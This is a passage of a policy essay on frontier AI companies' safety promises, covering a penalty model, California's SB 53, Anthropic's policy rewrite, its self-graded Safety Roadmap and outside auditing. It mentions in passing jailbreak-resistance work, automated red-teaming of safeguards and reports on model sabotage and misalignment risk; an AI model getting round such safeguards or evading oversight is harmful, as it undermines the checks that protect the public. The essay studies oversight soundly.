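This assumes that the company cannot reduce its chance of failing, which is often untrue. Suppose that spending 2 points would cut that chance from 25% to 5%. With a penalty of 10, the company would not spend them, because the firm promise would be worth 7.6 with the spending and 8 without it. With a penalty of 40, the firm promise would be worth 6.4 with the spending, compared with 5 for the vague promise, so the higher penalty would make the company safer. But if the same improvement cost 4 points, the firm promise would be worth only 4.4, and the company would choose the vague one.

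The effect of a higher penalty for breaking a promise depends largely on how much a company gives up by keeping it. A company that can easily publish a report on time will probably respond to scrutiny by publishing it. It may respond differently to scrutiny of a promise to stop training models while its rivals continue.

### The document Anthropic wrote for the law

California's SB 53 raised the penalty for breaking certain promises. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that companies would be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the requirement, while its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

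Gallagher writes that the new document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She sees this as a company treating a law as an exercise in minimizing its commitments, and the example suggests companies would behave the same way under closer scrutiny. The company left its firm promise where California could not fine it for a breach and put the vaguer one where the state could.

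Anthropic gave a different account, in which the compliance document would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the voluntary policy would describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. The two documents also cover different dangers. Anthropic (2026) lists cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats and harmful manipulation under the compliance framework, whereas the thresholds in the voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Even before the February 2026 rewrite, cyberattacks were not a formal category in the voluntary policy, according to GovAI, so Anthropic could not simply have submitted that policy to California.

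That explains why Anthropic needed a broader document but not why it wrote a less detailed one, since it could have added cyberattacks to the detailed policy. Ordinary legal caution seems a likelier reason than the fine, because Anthropic would earn the maximum penalty of $1 million in about 26 minutes at the revenue of nearly $20 billion a year that Gallagher cites. Lawyers tend to keep detail out of any document that a state can enforce, partly because nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

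In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". About two months later it openly dropped its pause pledge, which the law did not cover. Separating the documents may also protect the company less than it seems to. California's suit against OpenAI cites the company's own internal policies, and if the state wins, developers will have a reason to promise less in their voluntary documents as well.

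### Pressure to find nothing dangerous

A firm promise can also distort the judgment of the people who decide whether it applies. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's policy, has described this happening there.

The old policy had two thresholds that Anthropic had not yet reached, one for models that could help build much more dangerous weapons and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Staff generally understood that crossing either would require security good enough to stop government-backed hackers. Leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build that security in time except by pausing, possibly for years. Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He also thought it would do the public little good, because the evidence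 would be too ambiguous to convince other developers or governments.

Gallagher quotes him as writing that under those conditions there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities. But he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

Anthropic's records are consistent with this. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to publish an explanation of how it had reduced the risks of misalignment. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised when it released an earlier model.

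The same record is also consistent with honest uncertainty. Anthropic said that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing them did not show the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and newer models are available by the time such studies finish. Pressure and uncertainty make each other worse, because people with a strong reason to prefer one answer can choose it more easily when the evidence is unclear.

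Karnofsky also gives an example of a firm promise that worked. To meet its third safety level, Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) on chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have achieved this without something like the policy, because many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. This ambitious but achievable goal matches the case in the earlier example where the improvement costs 2 points, while security against governments resembles the case where it costs more.

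Karnofsky gives the clearest testimony in favor of Stein-Perlman's objection. He wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat any loosening of it as dishonorable. He had a stake in the argument, though, since he was defending a change that he had led and that benefited his employer.

But his timeline suggests another cause. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, before Lovely's article appeared and SB 53 became law, and the problems he describes came mostly from what the company would lose by pausing. It would have faced those losses even without outside scrutiny. He thinks the effect of scrutiny was to make the old policy hard to revise.

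It is also unclear why other companies have weakened their commitments. About six months after SB 53 took effect, xAI removed its limit on lying. It may have wanted to avoid a legal risk, or it may have dropped the limit because the test was flawed and counted role-playing as lying. GovAI suggests a cause unrelated to penalties. Many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they may use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own.

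### How Anthropic has graded itself

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared," and promised to grade its progress openly. It had considered keeping the pledge and defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy.

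Early evidence comes from Anthropic's Roadmap. Anthropic (2026) logs each change with a date and a reason, and its *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of five goals that the company set in February and has since removed.

| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three experimental security projects | April 1, 2026 | Completed, with two projects under way by April 2 |
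| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29 |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Judged complete on July 8 |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behavior follow its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19 |
| Find jailbreaks internally as well as all outside bug hunters combined | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |

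Anthropic counts four of the five as achieved. The jailbreak result is the most convincing, because the goal included a test. The company compared its automated system with people who had competed for rewards to break the safeguards on biological weapons. Across 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and tied once. The system took one or two days, while the people had weeks or months. Outsiders know exactly what Anthropic claims, but they cannot check the comparison because the company has not yet published the details.

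The constitution goal was much looser. Anthropic had promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that Claude is safe, meaning to attack them in search of flaws, but admitted doing this less extensively than it intended. It had also begun checking samples of its training data against the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. Anthropic labeled the goal "retired" 18 days after the target date. An outside grader would probably have called it partly missed, though stopping the routine checks may have been a sensible use of staff time.

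The security projects that began in April also changed. One was a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, with its first phase due on May 15. On May 5, Anthropic moved that deadline to September 30 so that staff could work on basic security improvements instead. In October the company judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project, although it had not focused on physical security.

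A smaller edit shows how a company can describe a change favorably even in a good log. In February Anthropic promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days would begin when it deployed a model trained on the new version. If the company trains a model for several months before deployment, the public now waits longer. This slightly weakens the promise, and readers can see that only because Anthropic kept both versions.

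This treatment of missed goals is much better than that of most companies in the emissions study, which let their targets disappear without comment. It is also better than Anthropic's record for its main policy, where the reasons for the largest change appeared only in a linked post. The Roadmap is a counterexample to the worry about vagueness, because Anthropic's commitments became less binding and more specific at the same time. Anybody can check whether a company reported on October's goals in October, whereas few outsiders could have checked a promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

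Missing a goal, however, has no stated consequence. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be a strong enough incentive, though he calls this an open question. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, and he notes that "they decide what is a good argument". GovAI is more favorable overall but has a similar worry, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

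The goals also mostly concern work that Anthropic wanted to do anyway. Eight months of fairly honest grading on them is weak evidence of how the company would grade itself on a promise that could force it to give up a release.

### Setting minimum content by law

Legislators could stop companies from choosing vaguer commitments by specifying what a safety framework must contain. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, has argued against this. As Gallagher summarizes his argument, the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead, and SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength.

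Anthropic's experience supports Ball. In February 2026 it defined a threshold as AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified it 37 days later. If a legislature had written the same sentence into law, fixing it would have taken much longer, and companies would have had to follow an ambiguous rule in the meantime.

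But Ball's argument is weaker for rules about procedure, which do not depend on the state of the science. Stelling and colleagues found that a company that copied its competitors' best practices would score 75% on governance, which covers things such as who makes decisions and who audits them, but only 39% on analyzing risk. The median company scored 20% on governance, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. A law could require every developer to have an internal auditor and a named person with the power to stop a release, and leave the capability thresholds to people who can revise them quickly.

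Even detailed requirements leave room for vague wording. METR (2025) wrote an example framework to fit the EU's Code of Practice, which prescribes far more than California does. Under that framework, a company goes ahead only when it judges the risk acceptable, and independent assessment "may inform decisions".

Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but she does not want the companies to write them either. In American accounting, a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version for AI, though no such institution exists yet. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private bodies to compete at developing ways to achieve them.

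Politics may limit this remedy more than technology does. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that the governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds that across the states, the strictest bills failed and the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If legislators mostly require what companies already do, companies that promise and do less will also get weaker laws.

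### Rewarding admissions and grading conduct

Watchdogs and regulators could punish a failure less if the company reports it first. In the example, suppose the penalty is 40 for a breach that outsiders expose but only 10 for one that the company admits. A company that always admits its failures expects to lose 2.5 points, so a firm promise is worth 7.5, compared with 5 for the vague promise. The firm promise remains the better choice as long as the penalty for an admitted failure is below 20.

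Anthropic tried something like this in October 2024. Besides the three-day delay in its testing, it disclosed that it had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and not designed one set of tests to provide the safety margin that the policy mentioned. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

It drew two lessons, that the policy needed more flexibility and that compliance needed better tracking. Outsiders who want to encourage such candor should give credit for the disclosure and judge the looser rule separately. Otherwise a company could use each admission to justify dropping the rule it had broken.

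Graders could also look at what a company does, whether or not it promised to do it. If they caught 80% of failures to take a certain precaution, and imposed the 40-point penalty for each one they caught, the firm promise would be worth 2, the vague one −1 and silence −8. A company would then gain nothing by keeping quiet. Stein-Perlman favors this emphasis on what companies do. Similarly, Karnofsky says outsiders should compare companies' risk reports and roadmaps instead of the wording of their policies.

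The 80% is the weak part of this remedy because much of the conduct is private, which already limits the AI Safety Index. Grades of current conduct also miss whether a company has promised to continue it. A company that takes a precaution without promising to can drop it next month without having told anyone to expect otherwise. A useful scorecard would show the conduct and the promise side by side and base the grade on the conduct.

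### Outside auditors

Auditors could see evidence that is unavailable to graders. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR drew on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including an internal review, some monitoring results and a version of the report with five passages missing from the public version.

However, auditing alone could strengthen the incentive to be vague. Suppose an auditor catches every breach of a firm promise instead of 80%, but still cannot tell whether a company has broken a vague one. With a penalty of 40, the firm promise falls from 2 points to zero, while the vague promise stays at 5. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably conclude that it had, because the framework is so easy to follow. Auditors therefore need either a standard that the company did not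 write or permission to question the company's own account of the risk, as METR had.

Outside reviewers also need to be independent, which is hard in a small field. Karnofsky has explained that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. Partly for that reason, Anthropic at first required outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers, so management no longer makes these decisions alone.

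By December 15, 2026, the next date on its Roadmap, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on the same problem. It would cover how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.
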